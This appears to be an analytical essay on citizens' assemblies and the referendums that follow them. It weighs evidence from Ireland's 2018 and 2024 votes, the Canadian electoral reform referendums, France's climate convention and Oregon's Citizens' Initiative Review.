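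Farrell and colleagues defend the Assembly by pointing out that it reached the same broad conclusion as the electorate. That is a fair argument that the Assembly represented the public, but the agreement makes it harder to show that the Assembly had a large effect on the vote. If most of the public already favoured repeal, the referendum could pass without the Assembly persuading many people.

They reply that a lead in the polls could have disappeared. In earlier Irish referendums on moral questions, well-funded No campaigns had moved opinion substantially, and many observers expected a close result in 2018. The Assembly might have helped hold a majority together by giving voters arguments that other citizens had already examined. That is plausible, but nobody can test it without a comparable campaign that had no Assembly before it. A panel's support doesn't guarantee a majority. On the day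 they approved same-sex marriage, voters rejected the Convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates, and in 2024 they rejected two amendments that had followed a later assembly.

Some caution about the research on the Irish panels is also reasonable, because a small group of academics wrote most of it while helping to organise or promote the panels. Courant (2021), who observed the panels for 48 days and conducted 44 interviews, makes this point in *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms*. Farrell led the academic and legal team that advised the Convention, which included Suiter and Harris, and the Assembly's secretariat later helped to fund their research. They disclosed this, and they published the awkward finding that opponents of abortion were under-represented. But outsiders have studied the Irish panels much less than their fame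 would suggest.

### Did the Assembly break a deadlock?

Palese claims more narrowly that the Assembly helped break years of political deadlock. That claim is about politicians more than voters, and the evidence for it is better, at least on abortion. Governments had avoided another abortion referendum since 2002 despite calls from the United Nations and the European Court of Human Rights. Parliament put the question to the people within 13 months of the Assembly's vote.

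Marriage fits the claim less well. Fianna Fáil, the main opposition party, passed a resolution supporting equal marriage at its March 2012 conference, before the Convention's first working session. When the Convention voted a year later, a commentator on I-CONnect, a constitutional law blog, called the result "not unexpected" and the recognition of same-sex marriage "seemingly inevitable". The Convention may have given a cautious government a reason to name a date, but there was much less resistance to overcome.

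On abortion, the main objection to Palese's claim is that the deadlock had started to ease before the Assembly met. Ministers created the Assembly because they were already under pressure to act from Zappone, international bodies and public opinion, and the Dáil agreed to set up the follow-up committee before the Assembly had voted. The same pressure might have produced a referendum without any citizens chosen by lot, since an ordinary parliamentary committee could have held hearings and recommended repeal.

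It is harder to believe that such a committee would have proposed the same law. The Assembly's call for abortion without restriction as to reasons surprised political commentators, one of whom wrote in the Irish Times that the results were more liberal than most people would have imagined likely. A party that made the proposal first would have had to defend it alone. Once 64 per cent of a group of ordinary citizens had backed it, politicians could discuss it as someone else's idea, and eight months later the committee recommended a version with a 12-week limit. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the Assembly informed the process and sped it up. The documents directly support the claim that it informed the process, because the committee worked through the Assembly's recommendations and accepted some, but the claim that it sped up the process depends on a guess about what the government would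 otherwise have done.

The government's handling of the Assembly's other topics suggests how much depended on it. The Assembly also reported on ageing, the conduct of referendums and fixed-term parliaments, under the same promise that ministers would respond to every recommendation. By October 2018, according to Farrell and colleagues, the government had not responded on any of the three. None of them had been a condition of Zappone's support for the coalition.

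## When voters or governments turn down a panel's proposal

On 8 March 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments that had started in a citizens' assembly. The amendment on the family lost with 67.7 per cent against it, and the one on care with 73.9 per cent. The public broadcaster RTÉ (2024) listed the care result as the highest No vote in any Irish referendum since 1937.

A panel's proposal to change the constitution can fail at several points after the panel's last meeting. In Ireland the government rewrote the text before voters saw it. In British Columbia a majority voted Yes but fell short of the 60 per cent threshold, and in Ontario a majority voted No. In France the president promised a referendum that never took place.

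### Ireland rewrites the question

Article 41.2 of the Irish constitution recognises the support that women give the state by their life within the home. It has had little legal effect. According to The Irish Times' *Government's big idea is to replace a sexist dead letter* (2023), the High Court once used it to give a homemaker a share in the family home, but a higher court overturned the decision.

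In July 2019 parliament set up a citizens' assembly on gender equality. Its 99 randomly selected members met online during the pandemic, and on 24 April 2021 they announced 45 recommendations on subjects including childcare, pensions and domestic violence. Three of the recommendations required a referendum.

| Subject | What the assembly recommended | What voters saw in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | An explicit reference to gender equality and non-discrimination | Nothing |
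| Family | Protection for private and family life, not limited to the marital family | Recognition of families founded on marriage or on "other durable relationships" |
| Care | A duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community | A provision that the state would "strive to support" care within families |

The proposals changed late in the process. In December 2022 a parliamentary committee published draft wording for all three amendments in the Oireachtas report *Unfinished Democracy* (2022). Its text on care kept the duty to take reasonable measures that the assembly had proposed. In March 2023 the taoiseach (prime minister), Leo Varadkar, was still planning up to three referendums, with wording to follow in early summer. Government departments then examined the proposals in their own committee. In December 2023 the government approved two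 amendments, without the equality clause and with weaker text on care.

Seána Glennon, a constitutional lawyer, thinks the government chose that text to avoid an obligation that courts could enforce. In *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, Glennon (2024) contrasts this with the abortion referendum, where the government published a detailed plan for the law that would follow. But politicians had also altered the abortion proposal, and it passed, so changing a panel's text doesn't guarantee its defeat.

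### Why both amendments lost

The best evidence on voters' reasons comes from the Electoral Commission's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2025), based on exit interviews with 3,557 people. Vague or unsatisfactory wording was the most common reason for voting No in the family referendum, given by 27 per cent of No voters. The commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) gives higher figures from its voter survey, with 38 per cent objecting that "durable relationships" was poorly defined and 32 per cent finding the wording confusing. The commission probably grouped the answers differently, but wording was the most common reason in both publications.

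People who voted No were more likely to refuse an interview. Of those interviewed, 57 per cent had voted No on the family proposal, about 11 percentage points below the actual result, so the survey may misstate how common each reason was.

Many supporters of the assembly blame the defeat on the government's weakening of the assembly's text. That explanation fits the care amendment better than the family one. Some No voters told The Irish Times that the care wording didn't go far enough, and about one in ten No voters in the survey worried that it would reduce the state's responsibility. Another quarter said they lacked clarity or information. To pass, the amendment needed about a third of its No voters to switch. A stronger, clearer text might just have won that many over, if we generously assume that it would have kept every Yes voter.

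The assembly's recommendation on the family was no more precise than the government's wording. It asked for protection beyond the marital family but did not define which other families would qualify. Voters were not told what the consequences would be. The commission attributes their uncertainty to the lack of a legal definition and of any stated plans for welfare, tax, inheritance and immigration law. The government could have supplied both the definition and the plans under either wording.

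Timing made the uncertainty worse. Almost three years passed between the assembly's announcement and the vote, but the Electoral Commission had only 13 weeks, including Christmas, to explain the final text. The last information booklets reached households three days before polling. The commission has since asked for at least 16 weeks between publishing an amendment and the vote.

The campaign was also lopsided. In *Post referendum reflections*, Gallagher (2024) says Yes advocates kept stressing that the wording wasn't what they had wanted, while the conviction and passion were on the No side. Few people had a pressing reason to vote Yes. Glennon points out that the existing constitution did not clearly stop the government from helping carers or unmarried families, whereas it had stopped parliament from legalising most abortions. Turnout was 44 per cent, 20 points lower than in the abortion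 referendum. Gallagher calculates that only one in seven eligible voters backed the family amendment and one in nine the care amendment.

Conservative opinion explains part of the result. Constituencies with a higher Yes vote on abortion in 2018 also tended to have a higher Yes vote on the family in 2024; Gallagher found a correlation of 0.81. But support fell most, by 44 points, in two mainly working-class Dublin constituencies, which is hard to explain by conservatism alone. Fifty-four per cent of voters also said the government had done a poor job, although only about 7 per cent of No voters gave distrust or protest as their reason.

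More publicity for the assembly might not have saved the amendments. In the survey, 47 per cent of voters knew that there had been a citizens' assembly on gender equality. On the family amendment, 57 per cent of Yes voters knew this, compared with 41 per cent of No voters. When those figures are weighted to the actual result, about 40 per cent of voters who knew of the assembly voted Yes, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. This assumes that the No voters who refused interviews knew as much as those who agreed. Most voters who knew of the assembly therefore voted No, and the gap between the two groups may reflect other differences between them, as it may have in 2018.

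### British Columbia and Ontario: 60 per cent or nothing

Two Canadian provinces held referendums on panels' proposals before Ireland did. In 2004 British Columbia convened 160 citizens and a chair to study its voting system. Officials drew one man and one woman by lot from each of the 79 electoral districts and added two indigenous members. After most of a year's work, members voted 146 to 7 to replace first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes wins a district's only seat. They recommended the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats.

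The legislature had required the proposal to win at least 60 per cent of valid votes across the province and a majority in at least 60 per cent of the districts. In the referendum on 17 May 2005, it won majorities in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7 per cent of the overall vote, so it failed.

A 60 per cent threshold makes each No vote worth one and a half Yes votes. If *Y* people vote Yes and *N* vote No, the proposal passes only if

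*Y*/(*Y* + *N*) ≥ 0.6, which is the same as *Y* ≥ 1.5*N*.

Supporters of such thresholds argue that election rules should have wide agreement, because a temporary majority could otherwise write rules that keep it in power. That worry is weaker when the proposal comes from a panel whose members won't stand for office, though a governing party could still campaign for a proposal that suited it. The threshold also protects the existing system, even if most voters dislike it and no referendum ever approved it. British Columbia's legislature set its conditions before the assembly chose a system, so it couldn't have aimed them at the single transferable vote. Ireland requires a simple majority. Its marriage amendment, with 62 per cent, would have cleared a 60 per cent threshold by only two points.

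The 2005 majority's support may not have been firm. The province voted again in May 2009 on the same voting system and under the same threshold, and support fell to 39 per cent. By then the assembly had been over for more than four years, both sides had public money for their campaigns, and voters could see a map of the proposed districts. Any of these might explain the fall. The threshold did not affect the 2009 result, because the proposal would also have lost under a simple majority.

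Ontario's citizens' assembly had 103 members, one from each district, and a chair. In April 2007 they voted 94 to 8 for a mixed-member system, in which most members of parliament represent districts and the rest come from party lists. The system was meant to bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of the vote. In the referendum on 10 October 2007, 36.9 per cent of voters chose the new system, and it won a majority in five of 107 districts. It would therefore have failed even under a simple majority rule, without the 60 per cent conditions Ontario had copied from British Columbia.

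Voters in both British Columbia and Ontario had about five months between the assembly's final report and a referendum held on the day of a general election, so the timetable can't explain the difference in results. British Columbians had a more recent grievance, because in 2001 one party had won 77 of 79 seats with under 58 per cent of the vote. Ontario's proposal also required 22 more politicians and candidates picked by parties, which were easy for opponents to attack.

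Cutler, Johnston and colleagues (2008), in a chapter of *Designing Deliberative Democracy*, used surveys from the British Columbia campaign to study what voters knew. People who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal, even though many understood little about how the single transferable vote works. They seem to have used the assembly as a shortcut, trusting it because its members were ordinary citizens or had studied the subject. *When Citizens Decide* (Fournier and colleagues, 2011) compared the two provinces and found that the public in Ontario was less aware of its assembly. The evidence has the same weakness as the Irish exit polls.

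### Votes that never took place

Most panel proposals never reach a ballot. President Emmanuel Macron set up the French Citizens' Convention for Climate after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, had to find socially just ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulation. In June 2020 they delivered 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three.

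One of the remaining proposals would have added a sentence to Article 1 of the constitution saying that the republic "guarantees" the preservation of biodiversity and the environment and fights climate change. Macron announced a referendum on it in December 2020. But under the procedure he chose, the National Assembly and the Senate first had to pass the amendment in identical words. The National Assembly passed it in March 2021. The Senate, where the right had a majority, objected to "guarantees", which many senators feared would let courts put the environment above other constitutional principles. It passed a weaker version in May. The two chambers still disagreed after a second reading in each, and in July the prime minister, Jean Castex, announced that there would be no referendum.

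The disagreement over "guarantees" closely resembles the Irish one over "strive". Each panel wanted language that might bind the state, and elected politicians wanted to limit what judges could do with it. The Irish government weakened the text and put it to a referendum, but nobody could resolve the French dispute, so France held no referendum.

Macron's backing had more effect where he controlled the outcome. *What a genuine citizens' assembly needs* (2026), a post on the political blog Slugger O'Toole, reports that about 58 per cent of the 149 proposals took effect in full or in part. It attributes this to the convention's link to presidential authority and a budget about ten times that of its British counterpart. However, "in part" is a broad category, and in February 2021 the convention's members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10.

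Irish governments have shelved referendums too. The Convention on the Constitution recommended lowering the voting age to 16, and the government promised a referendum but dropped the plan in 2015. The Convention recommended about 18 constitutional changes in all, and by the end of 2018 voters had decided on three of them (marriage, the minimum age for presidential candidates and the offence of blasphemy).

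The share of the gender equality assembly's recommendations that never reached a ballot is misleading if it includes those that needed no referendum. Parliament or ministers could act directly on 42 of the 45. Of the three constitutional recommendations, one never reached a ballot, and the other two did so only after rewriting. The share is therefore one third for the constitutional recommendations, compared with 96 per cent (43 of 45) for the full set.

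A government that can choose among a panel's proposals can put the popular ones to a vote, drop the expensive ones and still present the result as the citizens' work. A legal duty to explain each rejection would make this harder to do quietly.

### A failed coupling, or a working check?

Academics disagreed about the Irish result within weeks. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, reports both sides in *What just happened in Ireland*. Eoin O'Malley, a political scientist at Dublin City University, argued that the vote showed the assembly was out of touch with the public and that parliament should handle such questions. David Farrell, who had advised the Convention, replied that the assembly had done its job and the government had largely ignored its recommendations. He wants more openness when officials decide what to put to a referendum.

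If O'Malley is right, the referendum worked as a check. Even a panel that starts out representative may end up supporting something most people don't want, and a referendum can only guard against this if voters are able to reject the proposal. Gallagher adds that without an assembly, a government might have proposed simply deleting the reference to mothers' duties in the home, with a strong chance of success. He asks whether panels should avoid questions about spending, since citizens who study almost any public service will conclude that it needs more money. The members of this assembly partly faced the cost, since they also voted that they were prepared to pay higher taxes if necessary, but they did not have to decide which other services should get less money.

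Farrell sees the same vote as a failure in how the assembly was coupled to the referendum. Voters can't reject a recommendation they were never shown, and a vote on different wording measures opinion of that wording. This is a fair defence of the assembly on the care question, but a weaker one on the family question, where the government kept the substance of the recommendation and still lost by two to one. Supporters could also use this argument to excuse any defeat, since a panel's text and the legal draft will always differ somewhat.

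A survey experiment before the vote could separate the two readings fairly well. Researchers would randomly assign voters to read either the panel's text or the government's, and tell half of each group about the panel and its reasons. If support rose sharply with the panel's text or with the explanation, the coupling would be at fault. If a majority still said No after reading the panel's text and its reasons, the public would simply disagree with the panel, and the referendum would have worked as intended. No such experiment accompanied the Irish amendments, so the care result in particular remains open to both readings.

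The government could also recall the panel once lawyers have drafted the amendment and ask whether the text still reflects its recommendation. If the panel endorsed the wording and voters then rejected it, it would be much harder to blame ministers for the defeat. Voters would learn the panel's answer before polling day, so it could still affect the result.

In the Canadian votes, the rules of the ballot matter more than the wording, because voters in both provinces decided on the system their assembly had recommended. In British Columbia, a majority supported the proposal in 2005, but it failed because it fell short of the required threshold. Ontario's voters did reject their assembly's proposal, but when people have barely heard of a proposal, a No vote mostly reflects a preference for what they already know. The French case can't show whether a No vote is a check on the panel or a preference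 for the familiar, because the public never voted.

### Ireland since the defeat

As of October 2026, Ireland does not appear to have called another citizens' assembly or committed to one. A month before the referendums, Varadkar told the Oireachtas (2024) that there was still a commitment to start one on education that year. The next coalition left it out of its programme and instead opened a Convention on Education in March 2026. Its 150 members include 30 children and young people, 30 parents, 30 school employees and 60 education stakeholders. The education minister, Hildegarde Naughton, defended the choice in The Irish Times' *Minister defends education convention as more appropriate than Citizens’ Assembly* (2026), saying that young people would have an equal say. But most of the seats belong to people with a professional or organised interest in schools, the groups that parliamentary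 committees already hear from.

The government has not accepted calls for an assembly on Irish unity either. In February 2025 it told the Oireachtas that it had no plans for one. In July 2026 it opposed a Sinn Féin bill to create one, and the bill fell (Slugger O'Toole, *Sinn Féin Propose Setting Up A Citizens Assembly on Irish Unity*, 2026). The government objected mainly to the bill's deadlines and did not cite the 2024 referendums. Nothing on record shows that their defeat made it lose interest in assemblies.

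Some politicians in Ireland's governing parties still want citizens' assemblies. In June 2026 James Geoghegan, a member of the Dáil for Fine Gael, called for one on artificial intelligence, digitalisation and technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His call does not commit the government to holding one.

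## A panel informs voters before they decide: Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

In Ireland and France, politicians decided whether a panel's proposal reached voters and how it was worded. Oregon gives its panels a smaller job that leaves politicians less room to interfere. A panel studies a measure that is already going on the ballot and writes a page about it that goes to every voter. The panel can't change the measure or stop the vote, and voters can ignore what it writes.

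Oregonians can propose a law or constitutional amendment by collecting enough signatures, a procedure called the initiative. Reformers introduced it in many US states in the early 1900s to get around parties and interest groups. Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues argue in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections* that campaigns now undermine that purpose by trying to outspend each other on advertising that is often highly misleading. The Citizens' Initiative Review gives voters information that neither campaign has paid for.

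Ned Crosby, who had developed the citizens' jury, first promoted the review in Washington state, which did not adopt it. In Oregon he worked with the two founders of a non-profit, Healthy Democracy Oregon. They ran an unofficial trial in 2008, and the legislature authorised an official one for the 2010 election. In 2011 the legislature made the review permanent, by 36 votes to 22 in the House and 22 to 8 in the Senate, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*.

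### What the law requires

The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum* (2023) sets out the rules. An 11-member commission runs the review as a semi-independent state agency. Panellists and moderators choose eight of the members from among themselves, six who have served on a panel and two who have moderated one. The governor appoints the other three on the recommendation of party leaders in the state senate. Most commissioners were therefore first selected by lottery, as panellists, which makes it hard for any party to take control.

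The commission selects one or more initiatives from the general election ballot and convenes a separate panel for each. When choosing, it has to consider how much a measure would cost or save, whether it would amend the constitution, and whether there is money for a review. It cannot review measures that the legislature sends to the voters.

Each panel has between 18 and 24 registered voters, drawn from a representative sample. The law ranks the characteristics on which the panel should match the electorate: place of residence first, then party affiliation, voting history and age. The commission may also consider gender and ethnicity. Party affiliation is closer to political opinion than any of the quotas used for the Irish assemblies, so matching on it gives some protection against a panel that leans to one side. It can't guarantee balance on the measure, since supporters of a casino, for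 instance, may belong to either party.

Panel members receive pay and travel expenses. They meet for at least 24 hours over three to five consecutive days, with two moderators who have experience in mediation. The measure's sponsors name two people to speak for it, and the commission names two to speak against it. Both sides get equal time unless a majority of the panel decides otherwise.

Knobloch and colleagues, who observed the 2012 panels, report that members spent Monday on orientation and heard both campaigns on Tuesday. On Wednesday they questioned witnesses they had picked from a list. On Thursday the campaigns made their closing presentations and members began drafting their text. On Friday members finished it and held a press conference.

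The panel produces a Citizens' Statement, which can contain a list of key findings, an argument for the measure, an argument against it, and additional policy considerations, each of up to 250 words. The additional considerations need the support of three quarters of the panel. Representatives of the two campaigns can comment on the drafts, but the panel decides whether to change anything. The secretary of state then prints the statement in the voters' pamphlet, the official booklet sent to voters before an election, with a notice that the statement expresses the panel's views and not the state's.

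Oregon votes by mail, so people can fill in their ballots at home with the pamphlet beside them. In an earlier survey that Knobloch and colleagues cite, 80 per cent of voters said they used it to decide. A state without such a pamphlet, or where fewer people used it, would have to find another way to get a panel's findings to voters.

### Measure 73: 21 to 3 against, and the voters said yes

The first official panel met in 2010 to study Measure 73, which proposed longer mandatory prison sentences. The measure would raise the minimum sentence for repeat offenders convicted of any of four major sex crimes from between 70 and 100 months to 25 years, and make a third conviction for driving under the influence of intoxicants a felony instead of a misdemeanour.

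After five days, 21 of the 24 members opposed the measure and three supported it. The Citizens’ Initiative Review statement gives the number of members who agreed with each key finding:

- Oregon already had mandatory minimum sentences of 70 to 300 months for these sex crimes (24 of 24).
- Mandatory minimum sentencing had not proven a significant deterrent to future offences of this kind (21).
- The measure would give prosecutors more leverage in plea bargaining and limit judges' discretion (21).
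- An unintended consequence was that 15- to 17-year-olds could face the 25-year minimum (20).
- Oregon spent a larger share of its general fund on prisons and related services than any other state (19).

The last finding is a statistic anyone could look up, yet five members didn't endorse it. They may have doubted the figure or thought it irrelevant, and a voter reading the tally couldn't tell which.

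The statement showed voters how each side used the same facts. The majority said the measure would cost 238 million dollars over ten years and require new taxes or cuts elsewhere. The minority described the cost as one fifth of one per cent of the general fund. The minority also claimed that statistics supported mandatory sentences as a way to reduce violent crime, which contradicted the panel's own finding on deterrence. The claim and the finding appeared on the same page, which also showed that few panel members believed the claim.

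In November 2010 Oregon approved Measure 73 with about 57 per cent in favour. Voters had the panel's advice and most of them rejected it, or never read it. The law allows for exactly this, since the panel's task is to inform the vote. Comparing panel majorities with results is still useful as a check on whether voters simply follow them:

| Measure | Proposal | Panel, for–against | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
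| 73 (2010) | Longer mandatory sentences | 3–21 | Approved |
| 74 (2010) | Medical marijuana dispensaries | 13–11 | Rejected |
| 82 (2012) | Privately owned casinos | 7–17 | Rejected |
| 85 (2012) | Corporate tax refunds to go to schools | 19–5 | Approved |
| 90 (2014) | Primary elections open to all voters | 5–14 | Rejected |

Voters sided with the panel majority on three of five measures, about what would be expected by chance. Five measures are too few to prove anything, and a different 24 people could easily have reversed a 13 to 11 majority. But these results don't suggest that voters follow the panels' advice.

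The casino measure's backers stopped campaigning before election day, after the panel had opposed the measure. This might have been the review's largest effect on any of these votes, but Knobloch and colleagues could not establish why the campaign stopped.

### How well the panels worked

A statement is worth reading only if the panel did its work properly. Knobloch and colleagues gave the two 2012 panels grades of B or better on every aspect of their deliberation, including how well members learned the basic facts and weighed the arguments. They also checked the panels' statements and found that testimony, documents or the text of the measure supported every key finding. Their one complaint was about a confused sentence on the social impact of casinos.

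At least half the members of each panel said afterwards that they had arrived undecided. In daily questionnaires, a large majority reported little trouble following the discussion and little pressure to agree with things they were unsure of. The exception was the Thursday of the panel on corporate tax refunds, when members were drafting their findings and nine of the 24 felt such pressure at least occasionally, two of them often. Having to agree on a few hundred words by Friday will put some pressure on slower or more doubtful members, and a longer panel might reduce it.

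This research, like the research on Ireland, calls for some caution. John Gastil, who led much of it, had proposed adapting citizens' juries to initiative elections in a book published in 2000. The 2012 team also thanked Crosby and the founders of Healthy Democracy for comments on the design and analysis. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and other researchers can check the experiments more easily than the grades, which depended on the observers' judgment.

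### How many voters read the statement

In the last two weeks before the 2012 election, Knobloch and colleagues commissioned a telephone survey of 800 likely voters. Among those who had already voted, 53 per cent said they had read the statement on casinos and 44 per cent the one on corporate tax refunds. Roughly two thirds of the readers found the statements helpful, or about 35 and 29 per cent of the respondents who had voted.

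Awareness of the review was higher in 2012 than in 2010, and it rose as election day approached. Knobloch and colleagues expected another increase in 2014 but thought the review needed a better page design and more publicity to reach more than a bare majority of voters. Gastil and his co-workers later reported that just over 40 per cent of voters sought out the statement.

These figures are probably somewhat high. The survey had a low response rate, and people who answer questions about an election are probably more interested in it than people who hang up. Some may also have said they read something they only glanced at. Even if the figures are right, around half the electorate voted without reading what the panel wrote.

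Pamphlet readers put only "a little" trust in the Citizens' Statement, about the same as in the official explanation of the measure and the official estimate of its cost. This is some evidence against the fear of blind deference, in which voters accept a panel's conclusion without being able to judge the reasons for it.

### What people learn from reading it

Unlike the Irish exit polls, the research on Oregon includes randomised experiments, in which chance decides who reads the statement.

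In one such experiment, conducted online shortly before the 2012 election, Knobloch and colleagues divided 400 Oregonians evenly into four groups. None had voted or seen the Citizens' Statement on corporate tax refunds. One group read the statement, another read the official explanation and cost estimate, the third read the arguments that campaigners had paid to print, and the fourth read nothing. All four then answered ten factual questions about the measure. Those who had read the Citizens' Statement did better than those who had read nothing on nine of the ten questions, and on average they got twice as many right. They were also much more confident in their correct answers than any other group.

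That was a single experiment with about 100 people in each group, on a tax rule that few voters can have understood beforehand. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) gives the best estimate. It pools experiments on 13 reviews held between 2010 and 2018 in Oregon, Arizona, California, Colorado and Massachusetts. The data cover 10,872 registered voters and 82 factual claims about the measures.

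Each voter judged several claims true or false and said how sure they were. The researchers scored each of the 67,120 answers from −2 (confident and wrong) to +2 (confident and correct). On average, people who read a panel's statement scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than people who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.24). Statisticians usually call an effect of that size small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader scored higher than about 57 per cent of non-readers, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

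Without the statement, 44 per cent of answers were correct, and reading it added about 10 percentage points. Wrong answers fell from roughly 30 per cent to 22. The article also reports that about 60 per cent of readers' answers were correct, which would be a gain of 16 points. The smaller gain is more believable because it fits both the percentage increase and the odds ratio that the researchers report. An odds ratio of 1.45 would raise 44 per cent to about 53 per cent.

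Gastil and colleagues tested whether the panel's statement adds anything to the official explanation that Oregon voters already receive for each measure, using the reviews for which they had data. People who read only the panel's statement got 50 per cent of answers right, compared with 44 per cent for people who read only the official guide. People who read both got about 60 per cent right, compared with 49 per cent for the guide alone. The researchers suggest that officials write technically and cautiously because they must stay neutral, while a panel can pick out what matters for the decision.

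The gains were uneven. Average accuracy improved in 12 of the 13 reviews, all except the first, on Measure 73. The researchers also tested 69 claims individually, leaving out those with too few respondents. Readers were significantly more accurate on 33 claims and significantly less accurate on three, with no clear difference on the rest. In 69 tests, one or two significant losses would be expected by chance alone. After a correction for this, 21 of the gains and none of the losses remained significant. There is therefore little sign that the statements misled readers, though on many claims there is also little sign that readers learned from them.

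All these tests measured knowledge soon after reading. A voter who fills in the ballot a week after reading the pamphlet may have forgotten some of it, and Gastil and colleagues recommend that future studies follow the same voters over time. The questions were also tailored to each ballot measure. A test on the broader subject, such as sentencing policy, would probably show smaller gains.

### Do partisans accept it?

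A voters' guide might have little effect because of motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept facts that suit one's side and reject those that don't. If this tendency were strong among the guide's readers, they would mainly learn what their party already believed, and a panel's statement could leave the two sides further apart.

Gastil and colleagues found little evidence of this. Among people who had read nothing, Democrats were slightly more accurate than Republicans, averaging 0.18 against 0.13 on the scale from −2 to +2. Reading the statement improved both groups by about the same amount. To check whether opposite effects on different claims were cancelling out, the researchers also examined 18 claims from two reviews on labelling genetically modified food. Democrats began with a clear advantage on three of these. On one of the three, Republicans gained more from the statement than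 Democrats did, the opposite of what motivated reasoning would produce.

The researchers take that last result as a hint that a panel's statement can make people want to be accurate. The hint is weak, because the result was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The finding that both parties learned about equally is much firmer, because it is based on more than 33,000 answers.

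The effect may not hold on every topic. Corporate tax refunds and food labels don't divide American voters the way abortion or gun control does. The researchers expect the review to work best where mistaken beliefs have not yet become ideological convictions. People with more faith in ordinary citizens' ability to talk through disagreements learned modestly more from the statements, but people with less faith learned something too.

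### From better knowledge to different votes

Learning about a measure doesn't necessarily change how someone votes. A voter may learn that Measure 73 would cost $238 million and still think longer sentences are worth the money. The pooled study measured knowledge and has no results on votes.

The main experiment on voting tested one of the two statements from 2010. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018) reports an online survey experiment in which reading the statement influenced how people weighed competing values, what they knew and how they intended to vote. The paper also analyses a telephone survey of voters. Those who had used the statement voted differently from those who had not, in a way that paralleled the experiment, but some findings were mixed.

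The experiment is stronger evidence than the telephone survey, because the survey has the same weakness as the Irish exit polls. However, people in the experiment reported their voting intentions minutes after reading a page, and campaigns have weeks to reverse any change before the vote.

The effect on a whole electorate is also much smaller than the effect on people who read the statement. If 44 per cent of voters read it, as in the 2012 survey on corporate tax refunds, and they gain the 10 points found in the pooled experiments, the share of correct answers across all voters rises by only 4.4 points. The gain could be even smaller if most people who choose to read the statement already know the subject.

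For Measure 73 to fail, about 7 in every 100 voters would have had to switch from Yes to No. If 44 per cent of voters had read the statement and it could sway only readers, about one reader in six would have had to switch, in addition to any who actually did. An effect that large is possible on an unfamiliar question but much less likely where most people have a settled view. In a close race, a far smaller effect would be enough to change the result.

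### Sion and Korsholm

Organisers have also tried the method in Europe. In Korsholm, a municipality in western Finland, a jury of residents wrote a statement before a 2019 advisory referendum on merging with the neighbouring city of Vaasa. In the Swiss town of Sion, 20 residents studied a national initiative on affordable housing before the February 2020 vote.

Korsholm and Sion each changed an important feature of the Oregon model. Korsholm's voters were deciding the future of their own municipality, which many people felt strongly about before the panel met, and the council did not have to follow the result. Sion was one town in a national vote, so its panel could inform local voters but had almost no chance of affecting the outcome. Swiss voters also receive an official booklet with the arguments on each proposal, which leaves a panel less to add.

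The two trials show that organisers can use the procedure in a different political system and on questions that did not come from an Oregon-style petition, but not that it has the same effects there. The pooled estimate of 0.18 standard deviations comes entirely from American reviews, so it may not hold in Finland or Switzerland.

### A commission without a budget

The Oregon review is secure in state law, but its funding is very insecure. The legislature created the commission without general state funding, yet the commission must pay for the panel members, the moderators, the meetings and the pages in the voters' pamphlet. It can accept public money, but the review has relied on private donors from the beginning. Philanthropy Northwest's *Bright Spot in Oregon* traces the idea for the review partly to a 2003 book by Crosby and Pat Benn, both philanthropists from Minnesota.

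The law bars the commission from taking money from political committees, companies or trade unions, and requires it to publish the name of anyone who gives more than 100 dollars in a year. These rules guard against capture, in which a powerful interest steers a public body. Capture would be a danger if a company could pay for the review of a measure that affected its profits. But the rules also exclude many of the organisations that usually spend money on ballot measures, and leave the commission dependent on foundations and individuals who may move on to other causes.

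Four months before each general election, the commission must determine whether it has enough money. If it doesn't, the law forbids it to convene panels or submit statements for that election. The timing makes fundraising harder. In 2026 the decision was due by 3 July, one day after the deadline for initiative signatures, so donors would have had to commit money before anyone knew for certain which measures, if any, would qualify.

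Some legislators have wanted to end the review. A bill introduced in the Oregon Legislature in 2015 would have done little besides abolish the commission. Representative Mannix tried again with the Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2125* (2023), which would also have loosened the rules on gathering signatures and ended official estimates of what measures cost. According to Open States (2023), a site that tracks legislation, the House sent the bill to its rules committee in January, and the session ended on 25 June with the bill still there and no vote taken.

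The commission still exists in law. The section that establishes it appears as current law in a commercial legal database (Counsel Stack, *§ 250.137 — Citizens’ Initiative Review Commission*, 2026). In 2025 the legislature abolished a group of public bodies that it considered obsolete, but the commission is not on the list that the legislative analyst Leoni prepared for the House rules committee (*SB 47 A Staff Measure Summary*). The governor signed that bill in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Open States, *SB 47*, 2025).

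### No panel since 2018?

No Oregon panel appears to have met since 2018, though the evidence is indirect. In 2023, Gastil and colleagues described their data, which end in 2018, as including every instance of the process. If they meant every American review up to the time of writing, there was none in 2020 or 2022. The last panel on a statewide Oregon measure may have met before 2018, because one of the Oregon reviews in the data was about housing in the Portland area only.

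There is even less evidence for 2024. The voters' pamphlets for 2020, 2022 and 2024 would show whether reviews took place in those years, since any Citizens' Statement had to appear in them. Until someone checks them, it is safer to call the review dormant than ended.

A long pause also weakens the commission. Eight of its 11 members are supposed to be former panellists or moderators. They serve four-year terms, and the people who worked on the most recent panels choose their successors. If there are no recent panels, nobody can choose them. The governor can fill a vacancy for the rest of a term, but that would give a politician more influence over the commission than the law intended.

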